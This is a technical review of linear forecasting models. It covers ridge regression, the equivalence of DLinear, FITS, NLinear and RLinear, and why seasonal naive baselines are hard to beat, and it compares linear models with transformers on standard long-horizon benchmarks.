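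If a model's only input is the value one cycle ago, and Σx² = 10 and Σxy = 8, least squares gives a weight of 8/10 = 0.8. Plain ridge regression with λ = 10 gives 8/(10 + 10) = 0.4, which is further from the seasonal naive weight of 1 and also departs from the least squares weight. Shrinking towards 1 instead of 0 gives 1 + (8 − 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.9.

The choice matters most when data are scarce. With 145 windows and 520 weights, at least 375 independent patterns never appear in the contexts. Plain ridge regression gives these patterns zero weight, while the other version treats them as the seasonal naive forecast would. Toner and colleagues start the model as a seasonal naive forecast, but this doesn't have the same effect, because the first refit replaces the starting weights with a ridge solution that doesn't depend on them.

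*Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) covers the general case, in which the weights shrink towards any values chosen in advance, and explains it in Bayesian terms. The penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing the data, that each weight follows a normal distribution centred on its chosen value. A larger λ means more confidence in that value.

*Don't Learn the Shape* (Honda, 2026) uses this kind of shrinkage in a much smaller model called FLAIR. For hourly data with a daily cycle, FLAIR splits the series into daily totals and each hour's share of its day's total. The hourly shares are averages over the last two days. Ridge regression forecasts only the daily totals, using at most four weights, and shrinks the weight on the previous day's total towards 1. With an infinite penalty, the forecast for tomorrow's total is today's total, so the result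 is nearly a seasonal naive forecast, except that the hourly pattern comes from two days instead of one. FLAIR computes solutions for 25 penalties from 0.0001 to 10,000 and averages them, giving more weight to those with a lower estimated error on new data.

A correction can also be fitted to the past errors of other starting forecasts, but a fitted model's errors on the windows it was fitted on are too small to be a fair guide to its future errors. The seasonal naive forecast doesn't have this problem because it has no fitted weights. Miao and colleagues avoid it by fitting the starting model on earlier data and the ridge correction on later windows.

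### One set of weights or one per channel

In a dataset with several channels, the forecaster has to decide which of them share weights. A per-channel model fits a separate W for each one, as Toner and colleagues did. A shared model stacks the windows of all the channels and fits a single W. A third option, the joint model, uses the past of every channel to forecast each one. For 17 channels with L = 520 and H = 336, the sizes are:

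| Model | Weights in total | Windows for each fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 174,720 | 132,345 |
| Per-channel | 2,970,240 | 7,785 |
| Joint | 50,494,080 | 7,785 |

The term "channel-independent" means different things in different papers. *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for one model shared by all channels, because each channel's forecast ignores the other channels. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) uses it for a separate model for each channel.

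A shared model can fit channels that behave differently. If one channel repeats every 4 steps and another every 6, copying the value from 12 steps ago predicts both exactly. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for noise-free series, if each channel follows its own linear rule based on its last p values, then a single linear rule covers all the channels. That rule may need as many past values as p multiplied by the number of channels, so the context must be long enough to hold them. A shared model fails when similar contexts should lead to different forecasts. If the best one-lag weight is 0.9 in one channel and 0.2 in another, a shared weight will be wrong for at least one of them.

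Separate weights can fit each channel more closely than shared weights, but they need enough data to do so. Wang and colleagues compared the two designs on the four ETT datasets, which each contain seven channels of measurements from electrical transformers. Two of the datasets have hourly readings, and two have readings every 15 minutes. The plain shared model had the lower mean squared error in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and forecast horizon. On the hourly dataset ETTh1 at 96 steps, for example, its error was 0.375, compared with 0.397 for the per-channel model. The exception was on 15-minute data, where each channel has about four times as many readings. There, the per-channel model had an error of 0.297, compared with 0.306 for the shared model.

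### DLinear, FITS, NLinear and RLinear

In 2023, researchers published four linear forecasters that looked quite different from one another and from a plain weighted sum. Toner and Darlow worked out which functions each one can use to map a context to a forecast. Two can express exactly the functions of ordinary linear regression, Wx + b, where x is the context, and the other two can express nearly the same set.

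DLinear splits the context into a trend and a remainder. The trend is a moving average, which is a linear operation, so it can be written as Mx for a fixed matrix M. The remainder is x − Mx. DLinear applies one weight matrix, B, to the remainder and another, C, to the trend, and adds the results:

B(x − Mx) + CMx + constants = (B − BM + CM)x + constants

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear model. Conversely, DLinear can reproduce any linear model with weights W by setting both B and C to W, since the terms with M then cancel. DLinear therefore represents the same functions as a linear model, using twice as many weights.

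FITS takes the Fourier transform of the context, applies a matrix of complex weights to the frequency coefficients, and transforms the result back into L + H values, the last H of which are the forecast. Each step is linear, so a linear model could produce any forecast that FITS can.

The reverse, that FITS can represent every linear forecast, holds only when the context is long enough relative to the horizon. For even L and H, each frequency in the context feeds (L + H)/2 + 1 output frequencies, which must be able to produce any pattern over the H future steps. This requires (L + H)/2 + 1 ≥ H, or L ≥ H − 2. Toner and Darlow show that this condition is also sufficient, because the part of the inverse transform that produces the forecast has full rank. The cloud example, with L = 520 and H = 336, meets the condition, but a context of 96 with a horizon of 720 does not. With those lengths, FITS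 has about 40,000 real parameters, too few to represent every 720 × 96 matrix, which has 69,120 entries. The result also assumes that FITS runs without its optional filter, which discards high frequencies and so rules out some linear forecasts.

NLinear subtracts the last value of the context, x_L, from every value, applies a linear model and adds x_L back. For one horizon step with weights a₁ to a_L and constant b, this is

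```
ŷ = x_L + Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − x_L) + b
  = Σ aⱼxⱼ + (1 − Σ aⱼ) x_L + b
```

The weights on the context add up to Σaⱼ + (1 − Σaⱼ) = 1, so every row of NLinear's effective weight matrix sums to 1. Any row that sums to 1 is also possible, because 1 − Σaⱼ is zero when the aⱼ sum to 1. Since each row sums to 1, raising every value in the context by 100 MW raises the forecast by exactly 100 MW. The same is true of the last-value and seasonal naive forecasts.

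RLinear uses instance normalisation, which rescales each context by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and reverses the scaling after the forecast:

```
ŷ = μ + σ( Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − μ)/σ + b )
  = Σ aⱼxⱼ + (1 − Σ aⱼ) μ + σb
```

Since μ is the average of the context, the middle term spreads the missing weight evenly over all L values, so the rows again sum to 1. Unlike in NLinear, σ multiplies the constant, so the constant has a larger effect after a volatile stretch. RLinear also has a learnable scale and shift for the normalised values, but on a single channel these only change b.

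All these models have closed-form least-squares solutions. For NLinear, Toner and Darlow subtract each context's mean from both the context and its target, then run an ordinary regression. For RLinear, they also append σ to X as an extra column, whose weights replace the constants.

The equivalence concerns which functions the models can express, so it guarantees the same forecasts only when they all minimise plain squared error on data that determine the weights fully. A ridge penalty breaks the tie, because a penalty on DLinear's B and C or on FITS's complex weights is not the same as a penalty on W. It also pulls the models towards different simple forecasts:

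| Model | Functions it can express | Forecast under a very large penalty, apart from the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear, DLinear, FITS (no filter, L ≥ H − 2) | Wx + b | Zero |
| NLinear | Wx + b, rows of W sum to 1 | Last value |
| RLinear | Wx + σb, rows of W sum to 1 | Average of the context |

### Formula or gradual training?

Developers usually train these models like neural networks, adjusting the weights in many small steps. If the models are equivalent, training should lead them all to the least-squares solution. Toner and Darlow checked this on ETTh1 with a context of 720 and a horizon of 336. After 50 passes through the data, the weight matrices of four trained models with normalisation looked almost identical to each other and to the matrix from the closed-form solution.

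They then compared forecasts on eight datasets and four horizons from 96 to 720 steps, always with a context of 720. They trained each model at least three times and kept the weights that did best on validation data. The closed-form solutions were better in 23 of the 32 settings (72%), though most margins were small. On the 15-minute dataset ETTm1 at 96 steps, the mean squared error was 0.306 for the closed-form solution and between 0.310 and 0.314 for the three trained models without normalisation. Training a linear baseline instead of using the closed-form solution therefore adds effort and randomness, usually without making it more accurate.

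One exception is exchange rates at 720 steps, where the closed-form model without normalisation had an error of 1.392, while the same linear model trained gradually had 0.717. The closed-form solution has the lowest possible squared error on the training data, so its much worse result on test data suggests overfitting. Stopping gradual training early keeps the weights away from that minimum, much as a penalty would. Toner and Darlow used no penalty, so these exceptions are evidence against plain least squares, not ridge regression.

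Normalisation also helped where least squares overfitted. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, it cut the closed-form model's error from 0.900 to 0.380, far more than any difference between the trained and closed-form versions with normalisation. FITS had a further advantage on the hourly ETT data. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, its error with normalisation was 0.428, compared with 0.460 for the closed-form model. Because of how FITS scales the Fourier transform, training changes its constants roughly L times more slowly than its weights. The constants therefore stay small, which Toner and Darlow believe protects FITS from overfitting.

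Miao and colleagues refitted RLinear by closed-form ridge regression, using shared weights and a context of 96 time steps. Their error was within 4.2% of RLinear's published error on all 12 of their datasets.

### What noise does to the weights

Wang and colleagues use characteristic roots to explain how linear forecasters behave. A series that follows a fixed linear rule, such as y(t) = y(t−4), is normally a sum of terms of the form C·rᵗ, where the possible values of r are the rule's characteristic roots. Substituting rᵗ for y(t) in this example gives r⁴ = 1, so the roots are 1, −1, i and −i. The root 1 gives a constant level, −1 gives a series that alternates up and down, and the pair i and −i gives a wave that repeats every four steps.

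Without noise, a linear model can forecast any series whose roots are all among its own. Wang and colleagues fitted five weights to the series 0.01t² + sin t, which has five roots. The same weights forecast t + cos t perfectly, because its roots are among those five, but failed on cos 1.1t, whose roots are different. Instance normalisation guarantees the root 1 by making each row of weights sum to 1, which reproduces any constant level. A normalised model can therefore handle a series that has moved to a new level.

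Noise adds spurious roots. In the extreme case, a series of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best forecast is always zero, and so is the best value of every weight. Wang and colleagues prove that the least-squares weights approach zero only in proportion to 1/√T, so halving them requires four times as much history. With the 7,785 windows of the cloud example, a typical weight would be only about 0.011, but 520 such weights would together add roughly 520/7,785, or 7%, to the expected squared error.

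A λ of 0.5 would barely shrink the weights, and halving them would take a λ of about 7,785. Even with that penalty, ridge regression can still forecast a series with a strong cycle well, because it shrinks patterns with a larger d² less. A daily wave with a d² of one million would keep 99% of its fit, while a noise pattern with a d² of 1,000 would keep 11%.

Wang and colleagues propose two other remedies. Reduced-rank regression starts from the least-squares fit and keeps only the few patterns that account for most of the variation in its forecasts. It removes the other patterns entirely instead of shrinking them gradually, as ridge regression does. The second method, Root Purge, feeds the model's own errors back into it as if they were a context. If the errors are pure noise, the resulting forecast should be zero, so Root Purge penalises the forecast's squared size during training.

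Both remedies help most when data are limited. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, Root Purge lowered the shared model's error from 0.375 to 0.359, but on the larger ETTm1 it lowered the error only from 0.306 to 0.305. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Wang and colleagues reported the best test result from three penalty strengths in their main comparison. But they also found that a wide range of strengths improved the average error on both datasets, so the benefit doesn't depend on finding one particular strength.

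Root Purge helped the per-channel models more, reducing their error on ETTh1 at 96 steps from 0.397 to 0.357, slightly below the shared model's. When both types of model used Root Purge, the per-channel models beat the shared ones in seven of the 16 ETT cases, tied in three and lost in six. Without it, they had won only one. Much of the apparent disadvantage of separate weights on these datasets therefore came from a lack of regularisation.

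## Why are such simple forecasts hard to beat?

Part of every series is noise that no model can predict, and simple forecasts often capture most of the rest. Three artificial series show how little this can leave for a better model to improve. The best possible forecast for each is known because it follows from the rule that generates the series.

### A fixed cycle plus noise

Suppose a series repeats the same pattern every m steps, with independent noise added to each value:

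y(t) = s(t) + e(t), where s(t) = s(t−m)

The noise e has an average of zero and a variance of σ². A perfect forecaster knows the pattern s but not the future noise, so its error is e(t+h), with variance σ². The seasonal naive forecast copies a past value along with that value's noise. For the first cycle ahead, its error is

y(t+h) − y(t+h−m) = e(t+h) − e(t+h−m)

The variances of independent noise values add up, so this error has a variance of 2σ², as it does in later cycles. The forecast gets the pattern exactly right, and its excess error comes entirely from copying old noise.

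Averaging the values at the same position in k past cycles reduces the variance of the copied noise to σ²/k, so the total variance of the forecast error is σ²(1 + 1/k). *The forecasters’ toolbox*, a set of UNM lecture slides, gives the same formula for a series without a cycle, where the forecast is the average of all T past values and the error variance is σ²(1 + 1/T).

If the noise is normal, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the standard deviation of the error, so the relative score is the square root of (1 + 1/k)/2:

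| Forecast | Error variance | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive (k = 1) | 2σ² | 1.00 |
| Average of 2 cycles | 1.5σ² | 0.87 |
| Average of 7 cycles | 1.14σ² | 0.76 |
| Average of 20 cycles | 1.05σ² | 0.72 |
| Perfect | σ² | 0.71 |

On such a series, no model can have an expected absolute error below about 0.71 times the baseline's, so the highest possible skill score is about 29%. A forecast that averages seven days already has a skill score of 24%.

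The lowest possible ratio of a model's error to the seasonal naive forecast's error depends on the shape of the noise, but for independent noise it is never below 0.5. The gap between two noise values is at most the sum of their distances from the median, so the seasonal naive forecast's expected absolute error is at most twice that of the best forecast. With rare spikes, the ratio comes close to 0.5. If a series jumps by 100 on a random 2% of steps, a forecast that never predicts a spike has a mean absolute error of 2.0. The seasonal naive forecast has a mean absolute error of 3.9, because it misses each spike and then predicts another one a cycle later.

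Chronos-2 has a skill score of 35.5% on fev-bench, measured on MASE. This is above 29%, so at least some of the benchmark's tasks must contain something other than a fixed cycle with normal noise.

With a long enough context, a linear model can average k cycles by giving each a weight of 1/k, as the earlier example did with two cycles and weights of 0.5. The 500 hours of context for Victoria's demand hold 20 full days. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) proves that, for a series without noise, some linear model forecasts exactly if the context holds at least one full cycle. When there is noise, averaging more cycles lowers the squared error, so least squares favours longer averages.

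If the pattern is smooth, a linear model can do even better, because it can also learn the pattern from neighbouring hours. Suppose the pattern is a constant level plus one daily wave. Averaging each hour over 20 days adds 5% to the perfect forecaster's squared error. Fitting the level and the wave to the same 480 hourly values requires estimating only three numbers, so it adds 3/480, or about 0.6%.

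But the model has to learn its weights from data. By the earlier estimate, fitting 520 weights to 7,785 windows of pure noise adds about 7% to the squared error, roughly as much as averaging only 14 past days would add here. *Low-hanging fruit* describes a similar effect, the forecast combination puzzle, in which a plain average of several forecasts often beats an average with fitted weights. One explanation is that fitting the weights adds noise.

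Averaging past cycles makes the forecast worse if the seasonal pattern drifts. If each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus noise with variance σ², copying the last cycle gives an error variance of σ² for the first cycle ahead. Averaging the last two cycles raises it to 1.25σ².

### A random walk

The last-value forecast is best for a random walk, because no model can predict the random shock that each step adds. If each shock has variance σ², the forecast's error variance h steps ahead is hσ².

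The seasonal naive forecast does worse than the last-value forecast at horizons shorter than m. It copies a value from m steps before the target, so its error contains m shocks and has a variance of mσ². With m = 24, its typical error one step ahead is √24 (about 4.9) times that of the last-value forecast. The two forecasts are the same at step 24, where both copy the latest value.

Skill scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of naive forecast. Averaged over 24 steps, with normal shocks, the last-value forecast has a relative score of 0.69 against the seasonal naive forecast, so a neural network that had learned only to repeat the latest value would get a skill score of 31%. That is more than a perfect forecaster gets on the fixed cycle with normal noise. Over a six-step horizon, the network would get 63%.

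Some real series, such as exchange rates, are close to random walks. *Pushing the Limits of Pre-training for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that a naive forecast was also a strong baseline on data from cloud computing operations, where readings are frequent. Statistical methods fitted to one series at a time generally did worse. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 study of several businesses, in which half the forecasts were no better than repeating the last value.

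### An autoregressive process

In *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, Nau describes the average of the whole past and the latest value as two extremes, with averages of recent values in between. A first-order autoregressive process covers a similar range:

y(t+1) = ρ·y(t) + e(t+1)

With ρ = 0 the series is pure noise, and with ρ = 1 it is a random walk. For values in between, the best forecast is ρʰ·y(t), which moves from the latest value towards the long-run average of zero as the horizon h grows. Its mean squared error is (1 + ρʰ)/2 times that of the last-value forecast. For ρ = 0.9, this ratio is 0.95 one step ahead and 0.54 at 24 steps. So even a perfect model would have a mean squared error only 5% lower than the last-value forecast's at one step ahead.

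In an autoregressive process of order p, each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus noise, with fixed weights. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the expected value given the past, which here is a weighted sum of past values. A neural network can therefore at best match a linear model with the right weights.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, prove that one simplified kind of transformer can't even match it with a finite context. They study linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The input is the context cut into overlapping windows, with an empty slot for the next value. A single layer fills that slot with

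ŷ = bᵀGAx

where x holds the last p values, b and A are trained weights, and G contains averages of products of nearby values in the context. G measures how strongly values at different distances are correlated, and the layer uses it to weight the recent values. In a short context these averages fluctuate by chance, so the weights on x fluctuate too, although the true weights are fixed. As the context grows, G settles down and the forecast can approach the best linear one.

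The theorem shows that even with the best choice of b and A, the layer's expected squared error at any finite context length n is strictly higher than the best linear predictor's. The gap shrinks no faster than c/n, where c is a positive constant that depends on the process. The main result assumes a single series, one-step-ahead forecasts, normal noise, and a stable process, in which the effect of each shock dies away. Zhou and colleagues extend it to a wider class of linear stationary processes with symmetric noise. Adding layers can reduce the error, but never below the best linear predictor's.

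Their experiments used artificial series of 50,000 values with p set to 3, 5 or 7. Linear attention came closer to a least-squares model with longer contexts and more layers, up to five, but never beat it. Softmax attention was slightly more accurate than linear attention but also failed to beat least squares.

The theorem doesn't cover full transformers or nonlinear data. A full transformer also has feed-forward layers and other components, which could let it apply fixed weights directly to the last p values and close the gap. Zhou and colleagues leave these components to future work. The gap is therefore a limitation of the simplified layer, but no model can beat the best linear predictor on the linear data the theorem covers, because that limit comes from the data.

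The comparison also favours the linear model because its weights are the best ones for a single known process, whereas a zero-shot forecaster meets a new process each time. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) studies this second case with noise-free sequences that each follow their own randomly drawn rule. The transformer has to estimate the rule from the context, and depending on how the input is encoded, this can amount to gradient descent. Recalculating the weights from each context only adds noise on a single fixed process, but a zero-shot model has to do it.

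Zhou and colleagues also show that linear attention's forecasts collapse towards the average when it feeds them back in as inputs. The best forecast of a stable process does the same, only more slowly, though Zhou and colleagues treat the collapse as a failure. With ρ = 0.9, the best forecast's squared error reaches half the variance of the series after about three steps and 99% after 22, so at long horizons a good model and a flat line at the average score almost the same.

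### When the simple forecasts must lose

In all three examples, the rule never changes and the past values contain everything there is to know about the future. Simple forecasts lose when one of these conditions fails, when the rule isn't linear, or when there is too little history to fit the weights.

After a sudden change of level, the seasonal naive forecast copies values from the old level for a full cycle. A longer average takes even longer to recover. One day after a permanent jump, a seven-day average is still off by six-sevenths of the jump, and if the jump is larger than about 1.1σ, copying yesterday is more accurate. A linear model's weights are a fixed compromise between calm periods and jumps. A pretrained model could use a long average in calm periods and switch to the newest values after a jump, but it couldn't predict the jump itself unless something in the context pointed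 to it. *CloudCons* (2026), a benchmark for cloud resource allocation, notes that classical methods, including the seasonal naive forecast, often forecast bursty workloads poorly. Yet the seasonal naive forecast beat all six pretrained models on Huawei's cloud data, so bursts alone don't guarantee that a pretrained model will be more accurate.

When a series grows, the seasonal naive forecast lags it by at least one cycle. If monthly sales grow by 2% a month, copying the same month last year gives a forecast 21% too low. A linear model can multiply last year's value by 1.27 instead, but only if it has learned that growth rate and the rate stays constant. *TSMixer* (2023) analyses a rule that copies the last cycle and adds the full change in level since one cycle ago. If the trend moves by at most K per step and a cycle has m steps, the error i steps ahead is at most K(i + min(i, m)), ignoring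 noise.

However, the corrected rule copies the noise of three past values instead of one, so its error variance is usually 4σ² instead of 2σ². For the first cycle ahead, correcting for a steady trend is worthwhile only if the series moves by more than about 1.4σ per cycle. A pretrained model could use the context to estimate whether the trend is strong enough to follow, and training on similar series might help it detect growth that is levelling off.

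Cycles can also interact. In hourly demand, the previous day's values predict Tuesday well but Saturday poorly. A linear model can copy the previous day and add the difference between the same two weekdays a week earlier, but this rule also has an error variance of 4σ². A model whose weights depend on the context could copy Monday for Tuesday and last Saturday for Saturday, with an error variance of 2σ² each time, but it would need more than a week of context.

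A model that uses only past values can't account for known future events, such as public holidays and sales promotions. The seasonal naive forecast is wrong on the holiday and again the next day, when it copies the holiday's values. *Low-hanging fruit* suggests using sales from the last promotion to forecast the next one, and ridge regression can include promotions or temperature forecasts as extra inputs. A pretrained model has an advantage here only if it also accepts such inputs, in which case it could use them without many past promotions to learn from.

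Linear models can fail completely on nonlinear series. In the series y(t+1) = 4y(t)(1 − y(t)), which stays between 0 and 1, each value determines the next exactly. Yet for typical starting values, values at different times are uncorrelated over the long run, so the best linear forecast is the average. A network that recognised the rule from the context could forecast the next step perfectly. It couldn't forecast far ahead, though, because errors roughly double at each step, so an initial error of 0.001 makes the forecast useless after about ten steps. Milder nonlinearity is common in practice. For example, electricity demand can rise in both hot and cold weather.

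A pretrained model has the clearest opportunity to beat simple forecasts when the history is short. Suppose a new server has two days of half-hourly readings, or 96 values. A linear model with a context and a horizon of 48 steps each has only one training window to estimate 48 weights for each forecast step. The seasonal naive forecast needs only one day of data. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of how to choose the right cloud server size, uses Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 without further training, but trains a separate TSMixer network for each server and horizon.

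On a fixed cycle with normal noise, averaging the two days gives a relative score of 0.87, so no model could reduce the error by more than a further 18%. A pretrained model could achieve part of this reduction if it had learned from other series that daily patterns are usually smooth.

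## Do linear models beat neural networks trained on the same data?

On the most widely used datasets, linear models beat the transformers published between 2019 and 2022, often by a wide margin. Later networks closed the gap and sometimes beat the linear models, mostly by modest amounts. The result often depends on how much context each model gets and how carefully it is tuned.

### The nine standard datasets

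Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, used nine datasets that have become the usual test for long-horizon forecasts:

| Dataset | Measurements | Channels | Interval | Time steps | Length of 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electrical transformers | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 4 days |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 1 day |
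| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 4 days |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual clients | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 4 days |
| Weather | Temperature, humidity and other readings in Germany | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 16 hours |
| Exchange-Rate | Currencies of eight countries | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 | 96 days |
| ILI | Patients with influenza-like illness in the US | 7 | 1 week | 966 | 96 weeks |

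The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or 24 to 60 weeks for ILI. The nine datasets are less varied than they seem, because the four ETT datasets come from only two electrical transformers, each recorded at two intervals. ILI is also very small, with only 69 training windows and two validation windows (*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024)), so a win on it is weak evidence.

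Papers normally report the mean squared error after scaling each channel by the mean and standard deviation of its training data. If the test data vary about as much as the training data, always forecasting the average gives an error of about 1.

### One-layer linear models against five transformers

Zeng and colleagues suspected that transformers had looked good in earlier papers because they were compared with weak baselines. These baselines forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in as an input, so their errors could build up over a long horizon. The transformers mostly forecast all the steps at once. A linear model can do this too, so Zeng and colleagues tested three linear models (a plain one, DLinear and NLinear), which Toner and Darlow later showed to be nearly equivalent. Each model used one set of weights for all channels.

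Their opponents were LogTrans, Informer, Autoformer, Pyraformer and FEDformer. FEDformer was the best of the five on all the datasets below, which show the errors at a horizon of 96 steps:

| Dataset | Plain linear model | FEDformer | Last-value forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 1.295 |
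| Exchange-Rate | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

The plain linear model's error was 27% lower than FEDformer's on Electricity and 30% lower on Traffic, but the two were nearly equal on ETTh1. It lost to FEDformer at some longer horizons on the ETT data. NLinear, a variant that adjusts for the latest level of the series, beat FEDformer in all 36 combinations of dataset and horizon.

The last-value forecast does very badly on Traffic because it ignores the daily cycle. Its error of 2.723 is much higher than the error from always predicting the average. The seasonal naive forecast would have been a more informative baseline for Traffic and Electricity, but the last-value forecast was the only naive method in the study.

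On Exchange-Rate, by contrast, FEDformer's error was 83% higher than the error from repeating the last value. The linear model did no better than repeating the last value, as expected for series close to random walks. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the transformers overfitted to sudden changes in the training data.

Randomly shuffling the values within each context raised the linear model's error on Exchange-Rate by an average of 27% but changed FEDformer's by less than 0.1%. In a random walk, only the latest value matters for the forecast, so a model that forecasts equally well from a shuffled context can't be making proper use of that value. On ETTh1, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%, so the model did depend on the order of values there.

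In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues turned Informer into a linear model step by step. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, Informer's error was 0.865. Replacing its attention layers with linear layers reduced the error to 0.613, removing most of the other components reduced it to 0.454, and a single linear layer had an error of 0.400. The one test of whether more training data would have helped the transformers suggests it would not. On Traffic, FEDformer had a slightly lower error after training on one year of data than after training on the full set of about 17 months.

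### Was the comparison fair?

By default, Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 steps of context and the transformers only 96. On hourly data, that is two weeks against four days, so only the longer context includes the same hour a week earlier. On the Weather dataset, 96 steps cover 16 hours, which is too short to include the same time the previous day.

They chose these lengths because linear models underfit with a short context and the transformers tended to overfit with a long one. On Traffic and Electricity at a horizon of 720 steps, longer contexts helped the linear models a great deal, while the transformers stayed about the same or got worse. Giving the transformers 336 steps probably wouldn't have improved their results on those datasets. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a method, since a method that can use two weeks of history should be allowed to, but it doesn't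 show which architecture is better when both have the same information.

The experiment with Informer also provides results for a linear model with 96 steps of context, and they are mixed:

| Dataset and horizon | Linear model, 96 steps of context | FEDformer, 96 steps of context |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.400 | 0.376 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.515 | 0.506 |
| Exchange-Rate, 96 | 0.084 | 0.148 |
| Exchange-Rate, 720 | 0.763 | 1.195 |

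With contexts of equal length, FEDformer beat the linear model at all four horizons on ETTh1, by 2% to 6%. The linear model won at all four on Exchange-Rate, by 35% or more. The abstract's claim that linear models won "in all cases" therefore depends partly on their longer context, although the transformers lost on Exchange-Rate even without that difference.

Later studies often made the opposite choice. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) reports that most give every method 96 steps of history, which holds back any model that benefits from more. *Position* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on DLinear's published error on the Weather dataset at a horizon of 96 steps. Zeng and colleagues had reported 0.176, but papers that used the same settings for every model reported about 0.196. When Brigato and colleagues tuned DLinear, its error fell to 0.168.

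DLinear's reported error on ETTm1 differs enough between papers to change whether it ranks ahead of PatchTST. *vLinear* (2026) lists average errors over the four horizons of 0.387 for PatchTST, 0.403 for DLinear and 0.407 for iTransformer. Zeng and colleagues' own results for DLinear, with 336 steps of context, average 0.357.

### The reply from newer networks

PatchTST, published in late 2022, is a transformer that divides each channel's context into short segments, called patches, and applies attention to the patches instead of to single time steps. It comes in two versions, one with 336 steps of context and one with 512. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024), a review of the linear model FITS, lists these errors:

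| Dataset and horizon | DLinear | PatchTST, 336 steps | PatchTST, 512 steps | FITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 96 | 0.410 | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.386 |
| Traffic, 720 | 0.466 | 0.434 | 0.432 | 0.449 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.143 |
| Weather, 720 | 0.323 | 0.320 | 0.314 | 0.308 |

When given the same 336 input steps as DLinear, PatchTST had about 10% lower error than DLinear on Traffic and 14% lower on Weather at the 96-step horizon. At 720 steps, the gains were 7% and 1%. A longer context therefore doesn't explain PatchTST's improvement on the earlier transformers. PatchTST also beat FITS on Traffic, but on Weather, FITS, a better linear model than DLinear there, beat both versions of PatchTST at all four horizons.

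iTransformer, from 2024, treats the whole context of each channel as one unit and applies attention across channels. This lets it use one channel to forecast another, which a shared or per-channel linear model can't do. Its advantage in the original paper depended on how the results were combined. Brigato and colleagues note that it had the lowest error in 33.3% of the combinations of dataset and horizon. The share rose to 71.4% when its developers averaged over the horizons and treated the four ETT datasets as one.

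iTransformer seems to do best on Traffic, which has 862 channels. *XLinear* (2026) introduces a lightweight multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network whose layers are nonlinear despite the model's name. It had the lowest average error on six datasets but lost to iTransformer on Traffic, which the paper attributes to iTransformer's attention across channels. Brigato and colleagues looked for a more general pattern by comparing iTransformer with PatchTST, which handles each channel separately. iTransformer's results were no better on datasets with more similar channels. Their largest dataset had only 321 channels, though, so Traffic may still be an exception.

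### Small changes that change the winner

Each of these networks was the most accurate in its own paper. To find out which was best, Brigato and colleagues compared DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer and two other recent models, TimeMixer and TimeXer, on 14 datasets, training more than 3,500 networks in total. For each model, they tried up to 40 combinations of settings, including context lengths from 96 to 512 steps, and chose the combination with the lowest error on validation data. They then trained the final model three times from different random starting points.

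iTransformer seemed to win clearly. Its mean squared error, averaged over all the datasets, was 0.57, compared with 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. Nearly all of this advantage came from MotorImagery, a dataset of brain recordings on which iTransformer had an error of 1.69 and DLinear 4.59. Without that dataset, the four averages ranged only from 0.48 to 0.51. TimeMixer's average was in the thousands because its training failed on Exchange-Rate.

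The winning model also depended on the choice of horizons. Brigato and colleagues took six datasets and left out one of the four horizons at a time. TimeXer won when they left out the 96-step or 192-step horizon, DLinear won when they left out the 336-step horizon, and iTransformer won when they left out the 720-step horizon.

However, DLinear's win looks suspicious. The published averages imply that its error was 0.68 at 336 steps but only 0.47 at 720, while the other three models' errors rose from 0.43–0.47 to 0.57–0.59. The two DLinear figures may have been swapped by mistake. If so, DLinear came last in all four comparisons, and PatchTST won when the 336-step horizon was left out. The comparisons would still have three different winners, but none would be linear.

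DLinear looks better by number of wins. It beat PatchTST on six of the 14 datasets and TimeXer on seven. A Friedman test on these five models and a sixth that Brigato and colleagues built gave a p-value of 0.95, so differences in rank at least this large would be common if all the models were equally good. This doesn't prove that they are, because with 14 datasets, even a sign test, which counts only wins, finds a reliable difference only when one model beats another on about 11 or more. The Friedman test also ignores the size of each win, including iTransformer's large one on MotorImagery.

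DLinear was also the only linear model in the study, and it doesn't normalise its context. On ETTh2, PatchTST's average error was 22% lower than DLinear's. But in Zeng and colleagues' results on the same dataset, NLinear, a linear model that does normalise its context, had an average error 20% lower than DLinear's. Much of PatchTST's advantage on ETTh2 may therefore come from normalisation rather than attention.

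A revised version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extends it to eight models and about 5,000 networks and reaches the same conclusion.

### How far tuning can take ridge regression

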